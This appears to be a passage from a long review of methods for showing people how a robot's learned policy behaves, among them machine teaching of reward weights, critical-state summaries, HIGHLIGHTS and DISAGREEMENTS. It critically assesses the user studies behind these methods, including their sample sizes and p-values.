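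People are unlikely to be this precise. They can't always tell the best route from one that is almost as good, so Huang and colleagues also define approximate learners. A *deterministic* learner still eliminates a set of weights, but only if the run those weights predict is further than some threshold from the run it saw. A *probabilistic* learner instead multiplies the plausibility of each set of weights by $e^{-\lambda d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two runs and $\lambda$ is a constant, so it never eliminates any. For either learner, the distance can be the difference in reward, the average physical distance between the two paths, or whether they follow the same strategy.

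The same two mud runs are much weaker evidence for a probabilistic learner that uses reward differences with $\lambda = 1$. A robot with a mud cost of 1 would lose only 1 point by taking the 2-step detour, so a learner who sees the detour multiplies the plausibility of that cost by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, instead of eliminating it.

| Belief that mud costs 3 | Before | After the detour | After the crossing |
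|---|---|---|---|
| Exact learner | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| Probabilistic learner | 33% | 42% | 58% |

In this model, showing both runs a second time would raise the probabilistic learner's belief to 79%. A deterministic learner with a threshold of 1.5 points would learn nothing from either run, because each wrong cost is off by only 1 point. The learner model therefore affects how many runs the software should show and which ones.

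The software chooses the runs greedily. It computes what the robot would do in each available situation and adds the situation that most increases the viewer's modelled belief in the true weights. It repeats this with the updated belief until it has ten runs or no situation helps. In the mud example, it would pick the 2-step and 4-step detours in either order and ignore the 6-step one, since a robot with any of the three candidate weights for mud would cross there. For deterministic learners with a uniform prior, the greedy set is provably close to the best possible one, because each run rules out the same wrong weights regardless of when it is shown.

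### The driving study

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway with one other car. Their 21,216 situations varied the other car's position and speed, and whether the self-driving car had to merge right or keep going. Apart from situations in which the cars never interact, these fall into three kinds with two strategies each:

- **Merging:** The car speeds up and merges in front of the other car, or slows down and merges behind it.
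- **Braking:** It stays behind a car in its lane or changes lanes to pass.
- **Tailgating:** It changes lanes to escape a car behind it or speeds up.

The reward had five features, including distance to the other car, acceleration and turning. Their weights made the car "not overly cautious" about keeping its distance.

The exact learner needed only one run to identify the right weights, because every other candidate set would have produced at least a slightly different path in that situation. No human could measure a path precisely enough from an animation to do the same.

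The main experiment recruited 191 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched runs selected for either the exact learner model or one of five approximate ones. For each of six new situations, they then picked which of four possible paths best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and the rating was counted as negative if they picked the wrong path.

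Most approximate models did little better than the exact one. The best, a deterministic learner that compared physical paths, significantly outperformed exact inference (p = 0.025). This p-value is somewhat too low, because the researchers picked the best of five models using the same participants' scores. The number of runs had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03), which fits the saturation that Dragan and Srinivasa found.

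A follow-up tested whether chosen runs taught people better than random ones. It showed eight random situations to another 33 people, of whom 28 passed the check. To avoid an unusually good or bad sequence, the researchers generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one of median informativeness. Runs chosen with the best approximate model led to higher scores than random runs, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). Runs chosen for the exact learner appeared to do worse than random ones.

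People who had seen only one of the two strategies for a kind of situation also scored worse on the other strategy than people who had seen neither. For example, people who had watched the car cut in front of another car seemed to conclude that it always cuts in. The model's Bayesian viewer would not conclude this, because the same weights that make cutting in worthwhile at one distance make braking worthwhile at another. This is a serious problem for previews, because a badly chosen set of true examples can leave people worse informed than no examples would.

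Huang and colleagues responded by adding a coverage term. Once further runs no longer improve the modelled belief much, the software adds a run for each strategy not yet shown. They recruited 63 more people and kept the data from 53. People who saw runs chosen with both the best learner model and coverage did significantly better than the earlier random group (p = 0.049), but people who saw random runs with coverage did not (p = 0.159).

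| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Best approximate model against exact inference | 0.025 |
| Best approximate model against random runs | 0.23 |
| Random runs with coverage against random runs | 0.159 |
| Best approximate model with coverage against random runs | 0.049 |

The last result is the main evidence that the full method works, and it is fragile. The researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and correcting for even two would raise the p-value above 0.05. They also recruited the groups at different times. The paper reports a marginal overall effect of coverage (F(1,107) = 1.82, p = 0.07), but that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.18. The observation that led to the coverage term seems better supported. Across the test situations, people's scores correlated strongly with the number of helpful runs they had seen (r = 0.83), where a run counted against that number if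 it came only from the opposite strategy.

### People who imitate instead of inferring

The coverage problem suggests that some viewers don't reason about rewards. They may instead look for the most similar example they have seen and expect the robot to repeat what it did there. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compared summaries designed for viewers who infer rewards with summaries designed for viewers who predict by this kind of imitation.

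Their reward-based summaries used an algorithm that looks for a small set of runs whose half-space constraints cover everything the full policy implies about the weights. For the imitation-based summaries, they modelled a viewer who predicts an action from the actions shown in similar states, then greedily added the examples that left this viewer with the fewest wrong predictions. In simulations, learners usually predicted much less accurately when the summary didn't match the way they learned. In one grid world, for example, a simulated learner that inferred rewards predicted every test action correctly from a matching summary, but about one in five or fewer from a mismatched one.

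The researchers then showed summaries to 147 people. Some tasks came from a grid world in which the policy's actions depended only on the colours of tiles, and others came from a simulator of HIV treatment in which the policy chose drugs according to six blood measurements. The researchers disguised the disease and drug names, so participants saw bar charts with unfamiliar labels. Each person predicted nine actions that were not in the summary.

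| Average accuracy | HIV treatment | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for viewers who imitate | 45% | 38% |
| Summary for viewers who infer rewards | 33% | 37% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described matching new charts to similar ones, and only one described anything like inferring a goal. The imitation-based summary helped them significantly. In the grid world, the type of summary made no difference. The 20 participants (27%) who described reasoning about goals got 66% right, while the 11 (15%) who described imitation got 27% right. The other participants' answers were too vague to classify.

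These studies involved no robots, but they suggest that it is risky to build a preview around a single model of how people learn. People seem to copy examples when a domain is unfamiliar and reason about goals when it looks like navigation, and their approaches vary even within the same task. The gap between 66% and 27% doesn't prove that reasoning about goals improves predictions, since the people who described a goal may simply have understood the task better.

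### Demonstrations that surprise the viewer

A viewer also interprets each run in light of the previous ones. After watching the delivery robot take 2 extra steps to avoid mud, a person might reasonably expect it to take 4. Seeing it walk straight through the mud would then surprise them and teach them a lot. Lee and colleagues argue that standard IRL can miss this because it generates alternatives by changing a single action in the robot's actual path and then following the robot's own best policy. One such alternative steps around the mud at first and walks through it later, which makes no sense under any reward function. The alternatives don't include the complete detour that the viewer expected.

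The method samples sets of weights from a model of the viewer's current belief and works out how a robot with each set would act. It compares the real robot's possible runs with these imagined ones and picks the run that would narrow the belief most. After the viewer sees the first detour, for example, the samples might include mud costs of 3, 5 and 8. Robots with costs of 5 or 8 would take the 4-step detour, so seeing the real robot cross the mud contradicts those two values.

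The method also uses *scaffolding*, a teacher's practice of starting with simple material and adding difficulty gradually. One form shows increasingly informative runs. The other limits which features the runs cover, for example mud and steps first, then a battery recharging station and steps, and finally all three.

In the user study, limiting the features had no effect. Choosing runs according to the viewer's modelled beliefs improved people's predictions on difficult tests but worsened them on easy ones. In *Making Robot Policies Transparent to Humans Through Demonstrations*, an undated overview of this research, Lee suggests that the runs may have challenged people too early, without any feedback on whether they had understood. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. A preview that helps with subtle trade-offs but confuses people about ordinary behaviour isn't clearly an improvement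 for somebody deciding whether to switch on a robot.

A short paper by Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), a volume of workshop papers, develops the same idea in a more fully Bayesian way. Earlier Bayesian methods, including the one from 2017, search a fixed list of candidate reward functions that has to contain the true one. Choudhury and colleagues instead draw samples from a continuous belief over rewards. They score each action $a$ in state $s$ by

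$$R_E = \frac{P(a \mid s, R^*)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a \mid s, R_i)},$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward and $R_1, \dots, R_N$ are samples of what the viewer might currently believe. The score is high for actions that the true reward makes likely but the viewer would not expect.

Suppose the viewer has narrowed the cost of mud to either 3 or 5 and expects the robot to be noisily rational, with $\beta = 1$. If avoiding the mud takes 4 extra steps, a robot with the true cost of 3 crosses with a probability of 73%. Averaged over the two possible costs, the viewer expects a crossing with a probability of 50%, so crossing scores 0.73 / 0.50 = 1.46. If avoiding the mud takes 2 extra steps, going around scores 0.87. The method therefore selects the crossing as the demonstration.

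Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the method in a grid world with three goals and report that it produced better estimates of the true reward than their baselines. They had not yet compared it with existing machine-teaching algorithms or tried it on people. The learner in their test was a program, so the result does not show whether human viewers behave like the model.

### Tests, feedback and wrong answers

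Teaching software can also check what a viewer has understood. In Lee's method, the software shows a few runs about one fact, such as the lower limit on the penalty for mud, and then asks the viewer to predict the robot's path on a new map. If the prediction is wrong, the software shows a simpler run about the same fact and keeps testing until the viewer gets it right. Half-spaces alone can't represent a viewer who forgets or misapplies something, because two opposite constraints would leave no possible weights. The software therefore tracks many weighted guesses about what the viewer believes and adjusts them after each answer.

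In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) reports that feedback improved people's predictions in a later study by Lee and colleagues, but that there seemed to be a limit to how well they understood complicated policies. Narayan tried to raise that limit with a technique from mathematics teaching, in which pupils explain and correct a wrong solution. Pupils who do this sometimes remember the material better than pupils who only solve problems.

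The study used two robots in grid worlds, one of which was a version of the mud example. All 39 participants saw the same runs and received feedback on their answers. A control group only predicted the robot's path on new maps, while a second group also explained their predictions in writing. A third group saw a wrong path, usually a common mistake from Lee's earlier data, then explained the error and corrected it. Thirty participants returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later.

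None of Narayan's six hypotheses was supported. The groups did not differ significantly in how many paths they predicted correctly, either immediately (p = 0.53) or a day later (p = 0.87), or in how serious their mistakes were. Narayan nevertheless claims in the abstract that wrong examples and written explanations improve retention. The claim rests on both groups improving slightly between the two tests while the control group got worse, but these trends were not significant either (p = 0.59 for correct paths and p = 0.23 for the severity of mistakes). Only 8 of the 13 people who wrote explanations without seeing wrong paths came back for the second test, compared with 12 of 14 in the control group, which makes the trends even harder to interpret. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

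Most of the people who wrote explanations mentioned costs and trade-offs, and they tended to predict the robot better than the others. Narayan takes this as support for modelling viewers as people who infer rewards. This support is weak because the software had selected the runs for that kind of viewer, and only one to four people used each of the other styles of reasoning.

### Features the viewer or the robot doesn't know about

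All the methods that infer weights assume that the viewer knows which features matter. Huang and colleagues state this assumption and leave the problem of agreeing on features to future work. They also point out that a weighted sum can represent any reward function, because the features can be as complicated as necessary. But an ordinary viewer is less likely to know the features when they are more complicated.

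People may misunderstand a robot's objective even when they are told which features it responds to. In Lage and colleagues' grid world, some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to tile colours. The delivery robot has only three features, and Lee notes that people struggle to reason about statistical relationships among more than three variables.

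The coffee robot shows a worse problem, because the software that selects demonstrations can ignore the same things the robot ignores. If the robot tracks the length of the route and the distance to the edge of the table but not the laptop, moving the laptop doesn't affect any of the software's candidate reward functions, so the software has no basis for choosing a demonstration with the laptop at the edge. Its demonstrations could teach the owner exactly how the robot trades route length against distance from the edge without ever revealing that the robot will carry coffee over the keyboard.

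Machine teaching is much better suited to the robot that has a laptop feature but gives it too little weight. If the penalty is equivalent to half a metre of travel, the software might show one table where the robot takes a 40-centimetre detour around the laptop and another where it doesn't take a 60-centimetre one. From those two runs, the owner could work out that the penalty is worth between 40 and 60 centimetres of travel.

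### Robots that don't maximise their reward

The half-space argument also depends on the robot always choosing the best run for its reward. A planner can guarantee this in a small grid world, but a viewer who assumes a learned policy does the same will misread its mistakes as preferences. If the delivery robot mistakenly drives through mud when a 2-step detour was available, the viewer concludes that the penalty for mud is at most 2, when it is actually 3. A vision-language-action model that has only learned to imitate people has no reward function for its runs to maximise. Summaries for viewers who imitate avoid this assumption because they try to convey the policy directly.

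People can misread a robot even when it acts optimally. Scalise (2017), in *Human-Centered Design of Robot Explanations*, showed 90 online participants routes through a grid of grass and rock, then asked them to judge which terrain the robot preferred and to draw its route on a new map. When the robot preferred one terrain, people drew better routes after seeing it make two turns around the other terrain than after seeing it go straight. When the robot had no preference and turned at arbitrary points, seeing turns made people's drawings worse. Several routes were equally good for such a robot, but people apparently looked for a reason behind the one it took.

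Scalise also included routes on which the robot crossed some of the terrain its objective penalized because going around would cost more. These routes made people's drawings worse too. This is a problem for the mud example, where the crossing provides the upper limit on the cost. An exact learner treats the crossing as useful evidence, but a person may conclude that the robot has no reason to avoid mud. The effect may depend on order and context. Scalise's participants judged each map separately, whereas Lee and colleagues show the crossing to someone who has already seen a detour. In Scalise's data, additional turns partly offset the confusion from the crossings.

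### Predicting a robot and judging it

Most of these experiments measured whether people could predict what a robot would do. Participants in the driving study did not have to judge whether the car was safe to ride in, even though the researchers had given it a fairly aggressive style. Someone who correctly predicts that the car will cut in front of others may approve, object, or never consider whether it should.

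Being able to predict a robot's behaviour helps people judge it. If the owner of the coffee robot can predict that it will pass over the laptop to save half a metre, they only have to compare this with what they want. But the runs that best teach a reward function are not necessarily the ones that show whether the robot will do what its owner wants. Suppose the delivery robot works in a house with a white carpet, and its owner wants it to walk 10 extra steps to avoid a muddy patch. Watching it cross the mud to save 4 steps is enough for the owner to reject it. The run with the 2-step detour is just as useful for estimating the robot's exact penalty for crossing mud, but on its own it would only reassure the owner. Algorithms that pick runs by their effect on the estimate don't factor in what the owner wants. Neither do methods that pick critical states, which select for high stakes instead.

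People who get better at predicting a robot's motion can also take more risks around it. Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand beside the real HERB, as close as they could while feeling sure that its arm would not hit them. After watching videos of its reaches, they stood about 19 centimetres closer than before. Their average distance was then almost exactly the safe limit, and half of them stood too close to the arm. The increase in people standing too close was only marginally significant (p = 0.059), and some participants may have had trouble relating the videos to the room they were standing in. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer, because it would keep people from trusting the robot too much.

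## Showing the situations where the choice of action matters most

Machine teaching can show viewers small differences in how a robot weighs mud against distance. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) proposed showing them the moments when a wrong move would have serious consequences. They argue that in most situations, a robot's next action hardly matters. A self-driving car on an empty highway can drift or slow down slightly without much effect on the journey, but it has to brake if a car in front of it brakes hard. The second situation is a *critical state*, in which the policy strongly favors a few actions because the others would turn out much worse.

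A person who has seen what a robot does in its critical states can decide whether to deploy it and, if they have to supervise it, when to take over. Huang and colleagues imagine showing customers pictures of a car's critical states, which are a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk. One customer sees that the car would stop at an empty crosswalk and refuses to ride in it. Another accepts the ride but notices that no picture shows a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and is ready to take control if that happens.

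### Two definitions

Huang and colleagues trained their policies by *reinforcement learning*, in which a robot learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many such methods also learn an *action-value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$. It estimates the total future reward if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. One definition of a critical state compares the best action with the average one:

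$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a) > t,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions and $t$ is a threshold that the designer chooses.

Suppose the coffee robot can move the mug in four directions. On an empty part of the table, it estimates the values of the four moves at 10, 9.5, 9.8 and 9.7. The gap between the best value and the average of 9.75 is only 0.25, so a random move would, on average, do almost as well as the best one. Beside the laptop, the estimates are 10, 0, −5 and 1. Their average is 1.5, so the gap is 8.5. With a threshold of 5, only the state beside the laptop is critical.

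The other definition needs only the policy. It uses *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the choice of action is:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log_2 \pi(a \mid s).$$

A state is critical if the entropy of the robot's choice of action is below a threshold. The entropy is 2 bits when four actions are equally likely and 0 when one action is certain. If the coffee robot picks each move with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, the entropy is about 1.98 bits on the empty part of the table and 0.003 bits beside the laptop.

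This works only if the policy acts randomly in states where the choice of action matters little. Ordinary reinforcement learning may produce a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, even if the alternatives are nearly as good, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. They still found the value-based definition more reliable, because a policy can receive the bonus without varying its behaviour. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands at a maximum, the policy can choose randomly among commands above that maximum and always turn equally sharply.

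### Removing near-duplicates

Consecutive moments of a run are often almost identical, so the ten most critical states might all come from one near miss. For their driving study, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 time steps of each policy and kept the 1,000 most critical. They sorted these into ten clusters with k-means++, an algorithm that starts with widely spaced cluster centres, assigns each state to the nearest one and then adjusts the centres. They showed only the most critical state from each cluster and the policy's action in it.

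They measured how similar two states are by comparing the activity in the network's last hidden layer, just before it outputs an action. This groups situations that the policy processes in similar ways, which a person might not consider similar. If the network's activity is nearly the same for a cardboard box in the road as for a child, both may end up in the same cluster, and the viewer would see only one of them.

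### HIGHLIGHTS

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) presents a similar method that produces a *policy summary*, a small set of clips chosen to convey how a policy behaves overall. The algorithm scores each state by how much better the best action is than the *worst*. Over 50 simulated games, it keeps the five most important moments, each in a 40-step clip showing what came before and after. A new clip replaces the lowest-scoring one in the summary if its own score is higher.

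A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new clip with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. A less important clip can therefore stay if no other clip resembles it.

The choice of score affects which states people see. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) used a later version of HIGHLIGHTS that compares the best action with the second best.

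| Estimated values of four moves | Best − average | Best − worst | Best − second best | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.5, 9.8, 9.7 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.98 bits |
| 10, 0, −5, 1 | 8.5 | 15 | 9 | 0.003 bits |
| 10, 10, 10, −20 | 7.5 | 30 | 0 | 1.58 bits |

In the last row, three moves are equally good and the fourth takes the mug over the keyboard. This state scores highest on best minus worst but zero on best minus second best. However, Amir and Amir point out that when there are many possible actions, one of them may always be terrible, even if the agent would never consider it. A robot arm could slam the mug into the table at any moment, so best minus worst would make every moment look important.

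Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three agents trained to play Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were particularly misleading about the best agent, perhaps because it took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS when participants compared the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. Participants often mentioned that the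 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the 200-game agent showed Pac-Man being eaten.

People's confidence didn't reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, when they watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries instead of random clips, they were significantly better at telling the 400-game agent from the 2,000-game agent, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

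Viewers of such clips also can't tell how often the situations arise. A coffee robot that fails in one clip might fail daily or once in ten years. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that these measures tend to pick out extreme behaviour, which is useful when the stakes are high. But some of Amir and Amir's participants based their choice on a single event, and the researchers recommend that summaries also show how likely each situation is.

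### How people reacted to faults in Pong

Huang and colleagues ran two studies on Mechanical Turk. The first used Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, to test how people react to different faults in a set of critical states. The researchers assembled five sets by hand, each with at most one fault. One set was correct, one showed the paddle doing the wrong thing in a critical state, one was missing a critical state, and two included a needless state, in which the choice of move mattered little. A sixth group of participants saw no critical states and read only that the policy won 95% of the time. The study had 72 participants, about 12 per group.

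The wrong action made people less trusting of the policy, less willing to deploy it and more inclined to think it needed help (p < 0.0001 for each, compared with the correct set). A missing or needless critical state had no significant effect on any of these ratings. However, a comparison between two groups of 12 would usually detect only differences larger than about 1.2 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a milder reaction. People shown sets with these faults tended to take over more often in the two critical test situations, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.11).

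Correct critical states didn't reassure everyone either. Almost half of the people who saw them said they would take over in a critical test situation, even though they had just seen the policy handle a similar one.

### The driving study

The second study used two trained policies on a simulated highway. Each policy could only steer, and the other cars were all slower, so some crashes were unavoidable. One policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once per 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed once per 640 time steps, about 9% more often. Although the crash rates were close, the less-trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other handled. The less-trained policy's critical states were simpler on average, and at least two of them were needless.

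Huang and colleagues showed both policies to 60 people. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, another saw a one-minute rollout, and a third saw how the policy acted in random states. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine test situations, seven of them critical.

People who saw the critical states were more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. This result suggests that critical states helped people move towards *appropriate trust*, which means relying on a robot where it performs well and not where it performs badly. People who saw the critical states also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference was not significant.

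The p-value for taking control is probably too low. The test used 840 individual answers, 14 from each participant, which gave it 777 degrees of freedom. It allowed for some people being generally quicker to take over, but not for some reacting more strongly than others to the difference between the policies. It also pooled the seven critical situations, so it doesn't show that people took over specifically where the worse policy fails. Because the study used only one policy of each quality, the result might also depend on which ten states the software chose.

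It is also unclear how participants recognized the worse policy. The researchers point to its needless critical states, but in Pong such states had no significant effect on trust.

People who saw the critical states were less likely to take control of either policy than people who saw the other displays. Huang and colleagues count this extra trust as a benefit. But it means people who saw the critical states were more willing to leave the worse policy in control than people who watched an ordinary minute of driving, and the study doesn't establish that their extra trust was justified.

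### Dangers the robot doesn't recognise

The main objection to critical states is that the software finds them using the policy's own values or probabilities. Suppose the laptop is at the right-hand edge and the coffee robot has not learned to avoid it. The robot still estimates the four moves at 10, 9.5, 9.8 and 9.7, as it would on an empty table, and picks the first, which takes the mug over the keyboard. If that move is really worth −20, the four moves average 2.25, and the true gap between the best and the average is 9.8 − 2.25 = 7.55. The gap calculated from the robot's estimates is 0.25, so the software leaves this state out of the display.

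Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the states that people consider important. The display is therefore least reliable for weak agents' policies, which most need checking. Lage and colleagues mention a related problem, *blind spots*, where an agent acts wrongly because it can't tell important states apart.

Huang and colleagues reply that a missing critical state is itself a warning. They divide the situations that a supervised robot might meet into three cases:

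- **The person doesn't consider the situation critical.** They don't mind which action the robot takes.
- **The person and the policy both consider it critical.** The person has already seen and approved what the robot does there, so they can leave it in control.
- **Only the person considers it critical.** They should take control immediately.

The argument relies on people noticing what they were not shown. In Pong, the display left out balls arriving from above, which is about as simple as an omission can be, and people's trust still did not fall significantly. Driving has far more dangerous situations. If a driver has 25 of them in mind, ten pictures must leave out at least 15, even if the policy handles all 25. The driver can't tell whether a red light is missing because the car ignores red lights, because ten other situations scored higher, or because the red light was in the same cluster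 as a stop sign.

Huang and colleagues concede that their method puts "significant responsibility and mental burden" on the user, who has to know the task and generalise correctly from a few examples. They suggest using a learner model to predict how people will generalise, then adding states, critical or not, to correct mistaken conclusions. This could help when the designers know about a danger, but nothing would lead software that relies on the policy's own values to add the laptop.

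The software is also limited to states that occurred in the recorded runs. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested what happens when a robot later starts somewhere else. They trained an agent to reach a goal in a grid world with four connected rooms, always starting in the same room. Participants watched ten runs from that room. They then saw the agent start in a different room, where it usually failed, and chose which of three videos showed what it did next.

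| Runs shown beforehand | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random runs from the usual room | 4% |
| Runs containing the lowest-entropy states | 15% |
| Runs from a wide range of places | 36% |
| Guessing | 33% |

People shown critical states did worse than guessing. One of the wrong videos showed the agent succeeding, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one place does well everywhere. Even people shown the most varied runs did barely better than guessing, and each group had only ten people. In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given place, and their accuracy was similar with all three displays (63% to 69%).

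Consistent with these results, *Explaining robot policies* (Watkins, Huang and colleagues, 2021), by an overlapping group, reports that critical states help people understand a policy faster when there are many possible states. If conditions change after training, however, it is more effective to show states that the robot doesn't normally visit.

### Measuring the stakes in a simulator

Software can also measure how much a wrong move costs instead of relying on the policy's estimate. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, save a simulation at a chosen moment, let the policy continue and record its reward. They then reload the same moment many times. Each time, they force the agent to take $n$ random actions before the policy resumes control. The average loss of reward is what they call the state's *true criticality*:

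$$c = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R],$$

where $\pi'$ is the policy with $n$ random actions inserted and $R$ is the total reward from that moment on, with later rewards counting for less. The method needs a simulator that can return to a saved state and a reward to count, but no value function.

Grushin and colleagues compared this measure with scores based on the agents' own outputs. One Pong agent won almost every point, but its network's outputs seemed to understate the importance of some situations. A policy can therefore perform very well even if its outputs don't identify all of its critical states.

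True criticality can reveal dangers that a policy handles correctly without recognising them, but it fails when the policy confidently does the wrong thing. In the laptop example, the robot's chosen move is worth −20, while a random move is worth 2.25 on average. For a single random move, the true criticality is −20 − 2.25 = −22.25, so a ranking by true criticality would put this state last. A developer would have to look for large negative scores as well. The reward also has to include damage to the laptop, so someone must have thought of laptops beforehand.

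Other methods also use outcomes to find these situations. *RICE* (2024) describes StateMask, which trains a second network to find steps where random actions leave the final reward unchanged. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) uses a separate model that predicts the total reward from video. Software can also search for runs that fail, without using the policy's values.

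### Where two policies disagree

Comparing an agent's policy with a second policy can help identify which states to show. Amitai and Amir noted that summarizing agents separately can hide their differences. Two good agents may rate the same states as important and act alike in them, so their HIGHLIGHTS clips look similar even if the agents behave differently in other states.

Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, lets one agent play while the software checks what the other would do in each state. When the two choose different actions, the second agent continues separately for a few steps. The software records where it ends up, returns it to the point of disagreement and lets the first agent play on. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed. The importance of a disagreement is

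$$|V(s_1) - V(s_2)|,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the states the two agents have reached after those steps, and $V$ is the sum of both agents' valuations, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, and both end up in the same place, the disagreement has no importance. The summary shows the five most important disagreements, with both agents on the screen at once.

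In the first user study, 74 people judged which of two agents was better at Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The expert agent scored 110,000 points on average. A second agent, trained for half as long, scored 50,000. A third trained as long as the expert but was worse at perceiving oncoming cars, and scored 55,000. For all three pairs, people chose the better agent significantly more often with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS often thought the expert was indecisive, apparently because of one clip in which it jumped between logs.

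The agent with limited vision is the closest of these examples to the coffee robot that can't detect a laptop. Comparing it directly with an agent that could see the cars helped people recognise which was better. But they only had to choose between the two agents, not say what was wrong with the weaker one.

A second study tested whether people could describe how agents differ. In it, 45 people judged which of two cars on a simulated highway showed more of a particular trait, such as keeping its distance. For one pair of cars, they did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.014). Amitai and Amir attribute this mostly to chance, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On a question about another pair, people appeared to do worse with DISAGREEMENTS, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.187).

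Comparing two policies can reveal an error only if they don't both make it. Two coffee robots trained on the same dozen lessons might both follow the right-hand edge and carry coffee over the laptop, so comparing them would not expose the mistake. Jun Ki Lee's *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (2022) compares an agent with a baseline policy at automatically selected decision points. A useful baseline for the coffee robot could be a simple motion planner that avoids every object. It might take clumsy routes, but it would disagree with the learned policy at the laptop.

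### Policies trained by imitation

These user studies tested agents in games, grid worlds and driving simulators, and none involved a physical robot or a vision-language-action model. The trained agents had learned by reinforcement learning. A policy that has only learned to copy demonstrations usually has no action-value function, which is needed to compute any of the value gaps.

Entropy is still available if the policy outputs probabilities or can sample many actions for the same situation. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) and *HiPolicy* (2026) already use the entropy of imitation-trained robot policies, but to make robots work faster. *DemoSpeedup* speeds up demonstrations, and *HiPolicy* sets how often the robot acts.

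A policy trained with an entropy bonus has low entropy where other actions would earn less reward, but an imitator has low entropy wherever its teachers all did the same thing, for whatever reason. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend their approach only for policies trained with a maximum-entropy method.

Suppose everyone who taught the coffee robot pushed the mug straight ahead on the empty part of the table, but at the laptop half went left and half went right. If the robot imitated them perfectly, its choice of action would have an entropy of 0 bits on the empty part of the table and 1 bit at the laptop. Software that shows the lowest-entropy states would therefore show the empty part of the table, although a wrong move there would do no harm.

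Grushin and colleagues' measurement avoids this problem because its reward could be 1 for a successful delivery and 0 for a failure. It would require a lot of simulation, since testing 100 moments with 20 repeats each takes 2,000 partial runs. A single random command would barely move an arm that receives dozens of commands per second, so the software would have to insert many in a row. If the simulator is a learned video model, those random movements may also be unlike anything in its training recordings, which would make its predictions less trustworthy.

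Finding where policies disagree requires only their actions, not value functions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) defines *critical decision points* as states where policies for different goals prescribe different actions. There, the robot uses these states to infer a person's goal from the person's actions, rather than to show its own. A similar measure could find where two imitation-trained policies diverge, for example after learning from different teachers. Without value functions, however, the software couldn't distinguish a harmless difference in route from a risky one, such as carrying a mug over a keyboard, so a person would have to judge which disagreements matter.

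## Letting people ask questions, and searching for failures to show them

A summary of critical states doesn't let the coffee robot's owner ask about something specific, such as what happens near a laptop. Other software lets a person request clips of a particular event. It can also search for situations in which the robot fails or does something the person has specified, including situations that never came up in the recorded runs.

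### Requesting clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that answers queries with video. The system first runs the policy many times in a simulator and stores the runs in a library. A domain expert writes a set of *predicates*, true-or-false tests that a program can apply to every frame, such as "the car is in lane 1" or "the car is behind another car". The user then uses drop-down menus to choose how the clip should start, how it should end and, optionally, what should change or stay the same in between. The system shows up to four matching clips, chosen at random, and can load more.

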